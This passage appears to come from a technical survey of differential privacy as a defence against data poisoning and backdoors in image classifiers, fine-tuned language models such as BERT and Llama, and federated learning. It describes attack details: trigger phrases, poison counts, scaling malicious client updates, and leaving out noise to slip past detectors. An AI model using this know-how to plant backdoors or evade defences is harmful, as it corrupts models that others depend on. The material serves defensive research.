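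Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST, with model accuracies of 91.2% and 98.9%. Adding more noise to DP-SGD lowered both attack success and accuracy, and the size of the drop depended on the optimiser and learning rate. Clipping affected attack success differently when the noise was heavy, the clipping norm was small and the learning rate was low. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model barely learned what normal images look like but still learned the trigger, because it was striking and repetitive.

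PATE trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, as in the partition voting described earlier. The teachers vote on labels for a set of public images, and noise added to the vote counts helps hide the effect of any one record. A "student" model then trains on the labeled images, and the trainer releases only the student. PATE can also be set to label an image only if enough teachers agree.

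Razmi and colleagues used 200 teachers and set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as public data, which left each teacher about 200 images. Roughly 20 of these came from the attacked class, and half of those 20 had the patch. Some of the public images also had the patch, so the student could learn the backdoor if the teachers gave these images the attacker's label. With so few examples to learn from, the teachers probably disagreed about many of the patched public images, and the agreement threshold then excluded those images from the student's training. Raising the threshold greatly reduced attack success and reduced accuracy only slightly.

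PATE worked best against the strong CIFAR-10 attack with no noise, and therefore without differential privacy. Its protection came from splitting the data among teacher models and requiring them to agree. Adding noise also lowered attack success, but it greatly reduced accuracy, and ε was still 4 at a high noise level. The result doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks of this size, since 200 poisoned examples are enough to put one in every teacher's data.

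### Privacy for labels only

Label differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one label, and treats the images as public. The simplest method is randomised response, which replaces some labels at random before training. With ten classes and ε = 1, a label stays the same with probability e/(e + 9), or 23.2%, and changes to each of the other nine with probability 8.5%. This weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. But of 500 poisoned images with the same false label, about 116 would keep it, and only about 43 would get each of the other nine. Given enough poisoned images, a model can average out this noise, as it does for clean images.

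One of the two methods in the comparison, LP-2ST, trains in two stages on separate parts of the data. The first-stage model predicts the most likely classes for each image in the second part, and randomised response then chooses a label only from these. If the attacker's label isn't among them, it is always replaced. The other method, ALIBI, adds Laplace noise to the labels and uses Bayesian inference during training to estimate the original ones.

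With half the class poisoned on CIFAR-10, LP-2ST at ε = 1 reduced attack success to 39% with 78% accuracy. DP-SGD did best at ε = 0.5. When the attacker poisoned at most 10% of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD and both label methods stopped the attack completely at ε = 1, but accuracy was about ten points lower. Razmi and colleagues then searched for the largest ε at which each method kept attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1% or less with 10% of the class poisoned.

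| Method | Largest ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.5% |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| PATE | No noise needed | 85.0% |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% |

ALIBI and DP-SGD differ by less than a point, which isn't strong evidence that ALIBI is better. The researchers also chose each method's settings for high accuracy and low attack success, which a defender who hasn't seen the attack can't do. The privacy guarantee doesn't explain DP-SGD's result. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian limit allows attack success to rise from a 1% baseline to more than 50% with five poisons, a hundredth of the number that failed here.

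The ε values of the label methods mean something different because their guarantee compares two training sets with the same images. It covers an attacker who changes labels but not one who changes pixels or adds images. For a patch attack, the baseline therefore has to be a model trained on the patched images with correct labels, and the guarantee limits only the effect of relabelling them. It gives no protection against clean-label poisons, such as feature collision and gradient matching, because these attacks don't change any labels.

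### Text classifiers and fine-tuned language models

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested gradient clipping and noise on text classifiers, including BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. They put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts and gave these texts a false label. They measured the attack's success as the rate at which the model made the intended mistake with the phrase present, minus the rate at which it made the same mistake without the phrase.

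Clipping at C = 0.00001 without noise kept BERT from learning the backdoor on two of the three datasets. On DBPedia, which has 560,000 encyclopaedia entries, 500 poisons had no measurable effect, and accuracy was 99.2%. On IMDb, which has 25,000 film reviews, 100 poisons also failed, but accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 88.2% without the defence. On TREC, which has 5,452 short questions, the attack succeeded every time with 25 poisons. Even at C = 0.0000001, which lowered accuracy to 62%, it succeeded 16% of the time. The difference between IMDb and TREC isn't explained by the share of poisons, which was about the same in both. Xu and colleagues suggest that text length might explain it, because a two-word trigger is a large part of an 11-word question.

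Tests on larger language models are scarce. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, note that none of the earlier studies of DP-SGD and poisoning they discuss tested a backdoor on a large language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters, to classify 67,349 short film-review texts as positive or negative. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The attack inserted the string "cf" at a random position in each poisoned text and gave the text the attacker's label. They ran each setting five times.

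| Poisons | Success, no defence | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | Over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD at ε = 8 stopped 67 poisons and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points from the 95.8% that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data achieved. It was almost useless against 3,367 poisons. Waheed and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient direction that thousands of poisons share.

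They also say that the pattern follows the group privacy bound, but that bound weakens at far fewer poisons than the protection did. If δ was 0.00001, the Gaussian limit from a 1% baseline passes 50% at nine poisons for ε = 1 and at two for ε = 8, so it can't explain why 67 poisons failed.

Noise is also unlikely to be the main reason. If all 67 poisons had kept full-length gradients pointing in the same direction, their combined push would have been about 18 times the noise at ε = 1 and 110 times at ε = 8. The results for the two values of ε were close at every poison count. Clipping probably explains much of the result, since ordinary backdoors tend to rely on long gradients. A run with clipping and no noise would test this explanation.

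ONION, a simple filter, did better against large attacks. It deletes words that a language model rates as out of place, from both the training data and later inputs. It kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison count and lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger "cf" is easy for such a filter to detect, but a trigger made of ordinary words might go undetected.

These experiments all used classifiers. A model that writes text or operates a computer has far more possible outputs, and the results for Llama don't show how many poisons private fine-tuning would stop in such a model.

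### Starting from a poisoned model

Private fine-tuning gives no guarantee against a backdoor that is already in the base model. Differential privacy compares fine-tuning on two datasets from the same starting parameters, and both runs start with the backdoor. If the trigger still works 95% of the time after private fine-tuning on clean data, then p0 is 95% and the bound doesn't rule out a working backdoor. Clean fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so little in it trains the model to stop responding to the trigger. Clipping and noise might help preserve the backdoor by limiting how much the clean data changes the model.

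Some backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such persistence among attackers' usual goals. In the paper's tests, defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage. However, attacks that edit a model's weights directly were less effective on current open models than on older ones.

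A corrupted base model can also make new poisons more effective. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes base models with a unit that activates only if a chosen record is in the fine-tuning data. The unit brings the privacy leakage of DP-SGD close to its proved maximum, even for an attacker who sees only the finished model. The maximum still holds, but a defender can't count on attacks falling well short of it if the attacker also supplied the base model.

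Malicious training code is an even greater threat. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) found that DP-SGD stopped a backdoor in a model's code from leaking fine-tuning data but removed over half the benefit of fine-tuning, and that the malicious code could switch DP-SGD off.

### Measuring whether a defence works

Private training is random, so a tester has to repeat it with fresh noise. Even without a defence, the success rate of six poisons against Llama varied from 2.1% to 33.9% across five runs in one set of experiments. If a backdoor fails in all five runs, the chance that it works in the next could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure down to 5% requires 59 runs without a success. Testing more inputs on the same model doesn't help, because the results all depend on the same random draws. The tester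 also needs to vary the number of poisons, since DP-SGD would have looked excellent if Llama had been tested with only 67 and useless if it had been tested with only 3,367.

Attack success rates mean little unless accuracy is reported with them. When Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on DBPedia with a noise level of 1, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy fell from 98.3% to 7.9%, about the rate of random guessing among 14 classes. Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular groups of inputs. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) calls harm outside the attack's target "friendly fire" and recommends measuring it with and without poisoned data.

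They also show why private models need comparing with ordinary ones. They trained classifiers to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, and attacked single test images by adding five mislabelled copies to the training data. Relative to an ordinary model trained on clean data, loss on the target rose much more in the poisoned private model than in the poisoned ordinary one, with a median ratio of 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. The noise itself was increasing the loss, and the images that were easiest to poison were also those that private models most often got wrong. These classifiers used objective perturbation, not DP-SGD, and the attack had no trigger, but the same problem can arise in a backdoor test.

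A tester also needs the baseline p0, which the Llama results omit. At ε = 1 with six poisons, the model got nearly 10% of clean texts wrong but gave the attacker's label to only 1.3% of triggered ones. The model may have favoured the other label, which would make any attack look weaker.

The last comparison is with a non-private model of equal accuracy. The backdoor experiments here mostly compare private models with more accurate ordinary ones, so some of the protection may come from the private models learning less overall. For Llama at ε = 1, a tester could stop ordinary fine-tuning when accuracy reaches 90% and measure the backdoor then. If a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned examples also worked only 2% of the time in that model, stopping early would have protected it as well as clipping and noise did.

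## Federated training: limiting what malicious clients can do

In federated training, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one model together without pooling their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of them trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server then averages the updates and adds the average to the model. Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri have used differentially private versions of this method, according to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022).

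In federated training, a malicious client computes its own update and can send the server any numbers. This gives it more control than a poisoner has in centralised training, where one organisation computes every gradient and the poisoner can only choose records. The server also can't inspect the data behind a client's update, because that data never leaves the client.

### How one client can replace the model

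Averaging dilutes each client's update, but an attacker can compensate by scaling theirs up. Suppose 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round. The attacker trains a backdoored model, subtracts the current model from it, multiplies the difference by 30 and sends the result. The server divides the sum of all updates by 30, so the new model equals the backdoored one plus the honest clients' contributions. Late in training, honest updates are small and barely disturb the backdoor.

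The server can prevent this by clipping each update it receives. To obtain client-level privacy, it also adds noise. A round then has these steps:

1. The server picks each client with probability q and receives an update from each one it picked.
2. It shortens any update longer than a limit S to length S, and keeps its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped updates, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to each coordinate of the sum.
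4. It divides the result by m, the expected number of clients in a round, and adds it to the model.

This method applies DP-SGD to each client's whole update instead of each record's gradient. Scaling up an update no longer helps a malicious client, because updates of length 30S and 3,000S are both clipped to S, and neither can move the average by more than S/m. This limit is the same however many poisoned records the client holds. In the bounds, k becomes the number of malicious clients.

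The privacy guarantee requires the server to clip and add noise correctly, and to pick clients at random. An attacker who gets the same client into every round has more influence than a bound based on the sampling probability q accounts for.

Clipping is harder if the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of their updates. Each client then has to prove that its update is short enough without revealing it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the search for efficient ways to do this as an active area of research.

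### Norm clipping with weak noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one client for each of 3,383 writers. Each client had about 100 images, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which makes it harder to introduce a backdoor.

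The attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. In one setting, 3.3% of all clients were malicious, or about one per round, and in another, 0.33% were, or about one every ten rounds. Even without a defence, the attack became much less effective once the share fell below 1%.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Sun and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the limit S and trained the malicious update to stay within it. A limit of 3 still stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that the limit of 3 cut attack success in this experiment from 89% to 5%.

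Adding a little noise made the limit of 5 more effective and reduced accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to stop the attack, not to protect data. If 0.025 was the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average, one client could shift the average by 5/30 in a single round, almost seven times the noise, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

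*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported that a backdoor still worked despite clipping and noise when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a single round. Clipping and noise settings strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

### Who adds the noise

With central privacy, the server adds the noise, so clients have to trust it with their raw updates. With local privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it. This keeps the raw updates hidden from the server but adds more noise in total. If each of 1,000 clients adds noise of σS to its own update, the noise in the sum is σS√1,000, about 32 times what a trusted server would add.

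Local privacy also relies on the clients to add the noise. The server receives only the finished message and can't easily check whether a client drew the noise at random. A malicious client benefits from leaving the noise out, because its own update stays exact while the honest updates are noisy.

Naseri and colleagues compared local and central differential privacy. In their local version, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, which protects individual records. Their central version protects a client's whole contribution, so the same ε represents a different guarantee in each version.

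Their first experiments put one malicious client in every round. On EMNIST, the attacker changed one corner pixel and labelled the image 0, and each round used 24 of 2,400 clients. On CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled red cars as cats, and each round used 10 of 100 clients. On Sentiment140, the attacker wanted the model to classify tweets containing "I feel great" as negative, and each round used about 99 of 660,120 clients.

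| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | None | 88% | 92% |
| EMNIST | Clipping at 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| EMNIST | Clipping at 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| EMNIST | Clipping at 5, weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
| EMNIST | Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| EMNIST | Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| EMNIST | Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| EMNIST | Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
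| CIFAR-10 | None | 90% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipping at 10 | 26% | About 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local, ε = 2.5 | 10% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Central, ε = 2.8 | 8% | 78% |
| Sentiment140 | None | 95% | 80% |
| Sentiment140 | Clipping at 15 | 43% | About 80% |
| Sentiment140 | Local, ε = 1.9 | 20% | 58% |
| Sentiment140 | Central, ε = 2.2 | 15% | 55% |

The paper gives two different accuracies for local privacy at ε = 3 on EMNIST.

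Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of differential privacy defend better than clipping or weak noise. On EMNIST, whether that holds depends on the clipping limit. Clipping at 3 allowed 7% attack success, almost the same as central privacy at ε = 3, and kept about 12 points more accuracy. The Sentiment140 results are also less impressive because the task has two classes, so a model with 55% accuracy is little better than guessing and has learned little from honest or malicious clients.

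A model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments was harder to protect. With 51,548 clients and one attacker among about ten clients in each round, three backdoor phrases about London worked 78% to 83% of the time. Central differential privacy at ε = 1.2 lowered this to 39% to 50%, while accuracy fell from 19% to 16%.

The privacy guarantee doesn't account for these reductions. An attacker would need to control about 100 of the 2,400 EMNIST clients to have one malicious client among the 24 in a typical round. At ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.7, and the Gaussian limit rises from a 1% baseline to more than 50% with four malicious clients.

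Other experiments varied the number of attackers. With 100 EMNIST clients, all taking part in every round, central privacy at ε = 3 reduced the success of 10 malicious clients from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 30 malicious clients that also added noise, local privacy reduced attack success from 97% to 35% and accuracy from 96% to about 70%.

When the malicious clients left out their noise, local differential privacy made the attack stronger than it was with no defence, and honest users still lost accuracy. Naseri and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise restrict what honest clients can learn, while a client that ignores the rules isn't restricted and has more effect on the average. A defender who can't control the software on clients' devices therefore shouldn't rely on local noise to stop a backdoor.

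### Certificates against malicious clients

Xie and colleagues derived certificates for federated models from their privacy guarantees. They train many models privately and average the confidence that the models give each class. Let A be the average confidence in the top class and B the average for the runner-up. If changing one client satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, one malicious client can't change the prediction as long as

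A > e^(2ε) · B + (1 + e^ε)δ

The factor is e^(2ε) because the client might lower A and raise B at the same time. For k clients, group privacy gives the condition

k < (1/2ε) · ln[(A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

The experiments involved telling 0 from 1 in MNIST and aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, with 200 clients each, and judging the sentiment of tweets, with 805 clients. On MNIST, the largest certificates covered about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, at ε ≈ 0.63, with models that were 97% accurate on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the maximum was also four, at a confidence level of only 80%.

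The bound can stop guaranteeing a prediction with only a few malicious clients. Suppose the MNIST models' average confidence for an image is 99% for 0 and 1% for 1. At ε = 0.63, each malicious client can divide the confidence in 0 by up to 1.88 and multiply the confidence in 1 by up to 1.88. Ignoring δ, the ratio between them can fall from 99 to 28 with one client, 8.0 with two and 2.3 with three. With four it can fall to 0.64, which reverses the prediction. The δ of 0.0029 used in these experiments limits the certificate further, and it would cover only four clients even if every model were completely certain.

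Some of this weakness comes from the test, which is loose in the same way as Liu and colleagues' test for central training. In the example, checking only that the runner-up stays below 50% certifies five clients instead of three. If the guarantee is close to Gaussian, the limit is about seven.

The number of malicious clients that the certificate covers also depends on how the attacker gets in. Xie and colleagues assume that one client can change the sum of updates by at most S. That is correct for a client who joins, but taking over an existing client counts as two changes, just as replacing a record does, so a certificate for four joining clients would cover only two that were taken over.

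Stronger privacy didn't always increase the number of attackers the certificates covered. A smaller ε limits each attacker more, but the extra noise makes the models less confident, so A and B move closer together. The best ε was about 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for the tweets. When clients held different kinds of data, the models became less accurate, and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

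Xie and colleagues also certified models at record level, where each client runs DP-SGD on its own data. On MNIST with ten clients, these certificates covered about 12 poisoned records at ε ≈ 0.4. Client-level certificates at a similar ε covered about five clients and all their data. Xie and colleagues estimated this at roughly 1,250 poisoned images, although dividing MNIST's roughly 12,700 zeros and ones evenly among 200 clients would give five clients about 320. Record-level certificates don't cover a client that sends an invented update, because they apply only if malicious clients run the private training software as instructed and alter only their data.

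In tests of real attacks, multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made almost no difference because the server clipped them. The bounds on the attacker's expected cost were close to the measured results for small numbers of attackers but loosened as the number grew.

When the total number of clients is larger, the guarantee can cover more malicious clients, but they are still a very small share of the total. Sun and colleagues note that a realistic phone system might have 10 million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 in each round. With 10 million clients, 1,000 per round, 2,000 rounds and σ = 1, Bu and colleagues' formula gives μ ≈ 0.0059. From a 1% baseline, the Gaussian limit passes 50% at about 400 malicious clients, or 0.004% of the total. If attacks also required about 1% of clients to be malicious, as they did on EMNIST, the attacker would need 100,000. Neither the proof nor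 the experiment shows what happens between 400 and 100,000 malicious clients.

### Why local privacy can make manipulation easier

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that local privacy itself makes the server's results easier to manipulate, which is a deeper problem than clients skipping the noise. To protect its user, each message must depend only weakly on the user's data, so the server has to amplify small differences between messages to learn anything. This also amplifies the effect of false messages.

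Suppose 10,000 people each hold a value of +1 or −1, and a server wants the average. Each person sends the true value with probability 55% and the opposite value with probability 45%, which gives local differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.2. The expected average of the messages is a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies the average it receives by ten.

Suppose 100 people whose value is −1 want to raise the result. If they pretend their value is +1 but follow the protocol, they raise the expected result by 0.02, the same as lying in an ordinary survey would. If they skip the randomisation and always send +1, they raise it by 0.11. Nobody can recognise these messages as false, because honest people also send +1.

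Malicious clients can do more damage by manipulating their messages as privacy gets stronger. If m of n clients are malicious, they can shift an average by an amount proportional to m/n by lying about their data, or m/(εn) by manipulating their messages. Cheu and colleagues proved that no protocol in which each client sends a single message can avoid this for several basic tasks, including estimating an average gradient. If the malicious share approaches ε, up to a constant factor, the estimate can become useless. When the server counts how often people use each of d words, the possible shift is larger by a further factor of about √d.

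The theorem covers only one exchange of messages, but federated training repeats the exchange over many rounds. It also doesn't apply to central privacy, where the server adds noise after collecting the updates and doesn't need to amplify them. Cheu and colleagues suggest either checking that devices run the correct software or using cryptography to add noise the way a trusted server would, without revealing any client's data.

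Later attacks on neural networks support the warning. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested three locally private training methods on three datasets. They found that malicious clients could substantially reduce the model's accuracy, even when the server used rules designed to exclude suspicious updates. They also point out that the damage may be hard to undo, because honest clients can't simply train again if they have already used up their privacy budgets.

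### Combining noise with robust aggregation

A server can use robust aggregation, which ignores extreme updates instead of averaging all of them. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Another rule, Krum, favours updates that lie close to many others. These rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, but noise added by the clients makes those updates less alike.

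*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) illustrates the conflict between robust aggregation and client noise with a small simulation. Twenty clients trained a classifier on artificial data, and five of them sent updates that pointed the wrong way. The attack reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 67.7%. A trimmed mean raised it to 76.7%, but with client noise as well it was 65.1%. About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been more accurate than the combined method. The noise was also too weak to give good privacy.

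Researchers are trying to make robust aggregation and differential privacy work together. One approach adjusts the noise during training so that malicious and honest updates lie further apart before the server filters them. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) combines robust aggregation with clipping and momentum, which averages each client's gradients over time to smooth out noise. It aims to prove that training converges despite malicious clients. Earlier methods needed clean data on the server, impractical aggregation rules or an assumption that gradients never exceed a certain length. Even if training converges, the model may still have a backdoor, because it can do well on the honest clients' data and still respond to a trigger.

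The guarantee also depends on whether other defences run before or after the server adds noise. Xie and colleagues say that their certificates still hold when the server uses such defences, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. This reasoning applies to defences that use only the noisy result, such as pruning the finished model, but not necessarily to a filter that inspects the raw updates before the server adds noise. One client's update can change which other updates the filter keeps, so the sum may move by more than S and the server may need more noise.

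If clients add the noise themselves, the filter has to work with noisy updates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that privacy noise can hide malicious updates from the methods meant to detect them. At moderate privacy levels, their attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six leading defences, across four image and text datasets. They tried several countermeasures, but each one substantially reduced accuracy or privacy.

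This result is consistent with the certificates, because a record-level guarantee covers only clients that follow the private training procedure, and the attackers didn't have to. But it undermines the assumption that adding privacy noise to an existing detector can only make a federated system safer. A server that clips updates and adds the noise itself can inspect the updates first, but only if clients let it see them.

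## What the protection costs in accuracy and computing

Clipping and noise are applied without identifying which records are poisoned, so they reduce the influence of clean records too. This makes the model less accurate, especially on patterns that appear in few records. Recovering some of that accuracy takes more data and computing.

### How clipping and noise lower accuracy

Clipping biases the average gradient. Suppose a model consists of a single number, w, and training minimises half the squared distance between w and a record, averaged over ten records. Nine records have the value 0 and one has the value 10. Without clipping, training settles on their average, 1. With clipping at C = 1, the record at 10 pulls w up with a gradient of size 1, while each of the other nine pulls it down with a gradient of size w. These gradients cancel at w = 1/9, or about 0.11.

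Clipping removes almost nine-tenths of the tenth record's effect. This helps if the record is poisoned, but if it describes an unusual patient, the model fits that patient worse. More data doesn't correct this bias, because nine million records at 0 and one million at 10 would give the same answer. A larger clipping threshold C would reduce the bias, but the noise grows in proportion to C.

Noise does its damage by hiding weak signals. Suppose n training records share a pattern, and each pushes the model towards it with a force of aC whenever it enters a batch. As with poisons, the ratio of their combined push to the noise is naq√T/σ. When σ is large, this is about

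n · a · μ

where μ is the Gaussian privacy measure for one record. An ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27. If a = 0.1, a pattern shared by 1,000 records is 27 times as strong as the noise, and a pattern shared by 10 records is about a quarter as strong.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that differentially private training lowered accuracy more for classes and groups with few examples. One reason is that the model fits these groups worse to begin with, so their gradients tend to be longer and clipping shortens them more.

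### Why more data and larger batches help

At a fixed ε, a larger dataset usually contains more records of each rare kind, so n grows while μ stays the same. Larger batches also help, because they reduce the noise needed for a given ε relative to the batch size. When batches are small, each record has a bigger effect on the few it enters, so more noise is needed relative to the batch.

The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for a pattern in 0.01% of the records, with a = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. Each case uses the noise that Bu and colleagues' formula requires for an ε of about 1. The formula is least accurate for small batches, where it probably understates the noise needed.

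| Training records | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 4,000 | Batch of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 million | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

With a million records, sixteen times as much computing raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.7, and even larger batches would add almost nothing. Doubling the data helps little with small batches but almost doubles the ratio with large ones. McKenna, Huang and colleagues found the same interaction with a numerical accountant in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). Increasing the data, the batch size or ε alone soon brings diminishing returns, but increasing the batch size along with either of the other two keeps reducing the noise.

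### Accuracy of private image classifiers

In 2022, De, Berrada and colleagues showed that training could recover much of the lost accuracy by using large batches, averaging the parameters over training, and computing each image's gradient from several altered copies of it. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their networks classified 56.4% of its test images correctly at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, compared with over 90% for networks trained without differential privacy.

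Four years later, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still used these results as its DP-SGD baseline. Its method reached 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, but it protects only the images, not their labels. The guarantee could therefore cover an attacker who alters pixels, as in a clean-label attack, but not one who flips labels.

Private training is harder on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists accuracies of 32.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 8 and 39.2% for the best private method it cites, with its own optimiser between the two. Networks of similar size trained without differential privacy exceed 75%.

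Pretraining on public data improves the accuracy of differentially private models far more. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both datasets consist of everyday photographs, so the network had already learned most of what it needed. Pretraining may help less with a hospital's images, which may look nothing like the public ones.

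Mokhtari and colleagues ran tests on two medical datasets, one with 224,316 chest X-rays and one with 35,126 retinal photographs for training. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing. The hand-designed features in the table come from fixed mathematical filters, so only the small network that uses them has to learn from private data. CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned pictures from the web.

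| Images | Model | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Hand-designed features | None | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| X-rays | Wide-ResNet | None | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| X-rays | Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| X-rays | CLIP with a small network | LAION-2B | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Retinas | Hand-designed features | None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
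| Retinas | Wide-ResNet | None | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retinas | Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Retinas | CLIP with a small network | LAION-2B | 65.5% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

On the X-rays, the hand-designed features lose only 2.5 points at ε = 1, while the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch loses more than 10. Comparing a method with its own non-private version can therefore understate how much accuracy is lost to privacy. The best non-private models that Mokhtari and colleagues cite reach 93.7% on the X-rays and 95.1% on the retinas. An earlier private model, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 86.3% on the X-rays at ε = 1.

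Many of the techniques that De and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on the medical images. For example, training on several altered copies of each image generally helped with the X-rays but not with the retinal images.

### What public pretraining does to the guarantee

A guarantee for private fine-tuning doesn't cover poisons in the public pretraining data. Someone who adds 500 poisoned images to LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, hasn't changed any private record, so k is zero in the bound.

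A small ε does not necessarily mean that a model is safe from poisoning. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that using a pretrained model without training it on private data corresponds to ε = 0. Poisoned records at the hospital, however many, could not change such a model's answers because it never learns from them, but its pretraining data could still contain a backdoor.

*VaultGemma* similarly warns that calling a model private because of its fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, since the pretraining data remains exposed. The safest ways to avoid leaving pretraining open to poisoning are to use data that the trainer has vetted or to apply differential privacy to pretraining as well. The first limits how much public data the trainer can use, and the second, which Google chose, takes a lot of computing.

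### Scores of private language models

Google compared VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a recent model of the same size, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% |
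| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | Not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04% | 68.75% | 61.80% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.45% | 38.31% | 39.78% |

*VaultGemma* describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair for four of the six tests with GPT-2 scores, but VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by almost nine points on HellaSwag and 13 on ARC-Challenge. Most ARC questions have four possible answers, so VaultGemma's 26.45% is close to guessing. The largest gap to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of specific facts, as one might expect from the signal-to-noise calculation. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the two models.

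Small differences in the table may not mean much, because test conditions affect the scores. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, and the technical report give the same HellaSwag score, but the card lists the test as using ten worked examples and the report lists it as using none.

McKenna and colleagues studied how best to allocate a computing budget in private training. They trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then used a privacy accountant to predict results for other batch sizes and dataset sizes. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while private training at an ε between 1 and 10 typically needed 1,000 to 100,000.

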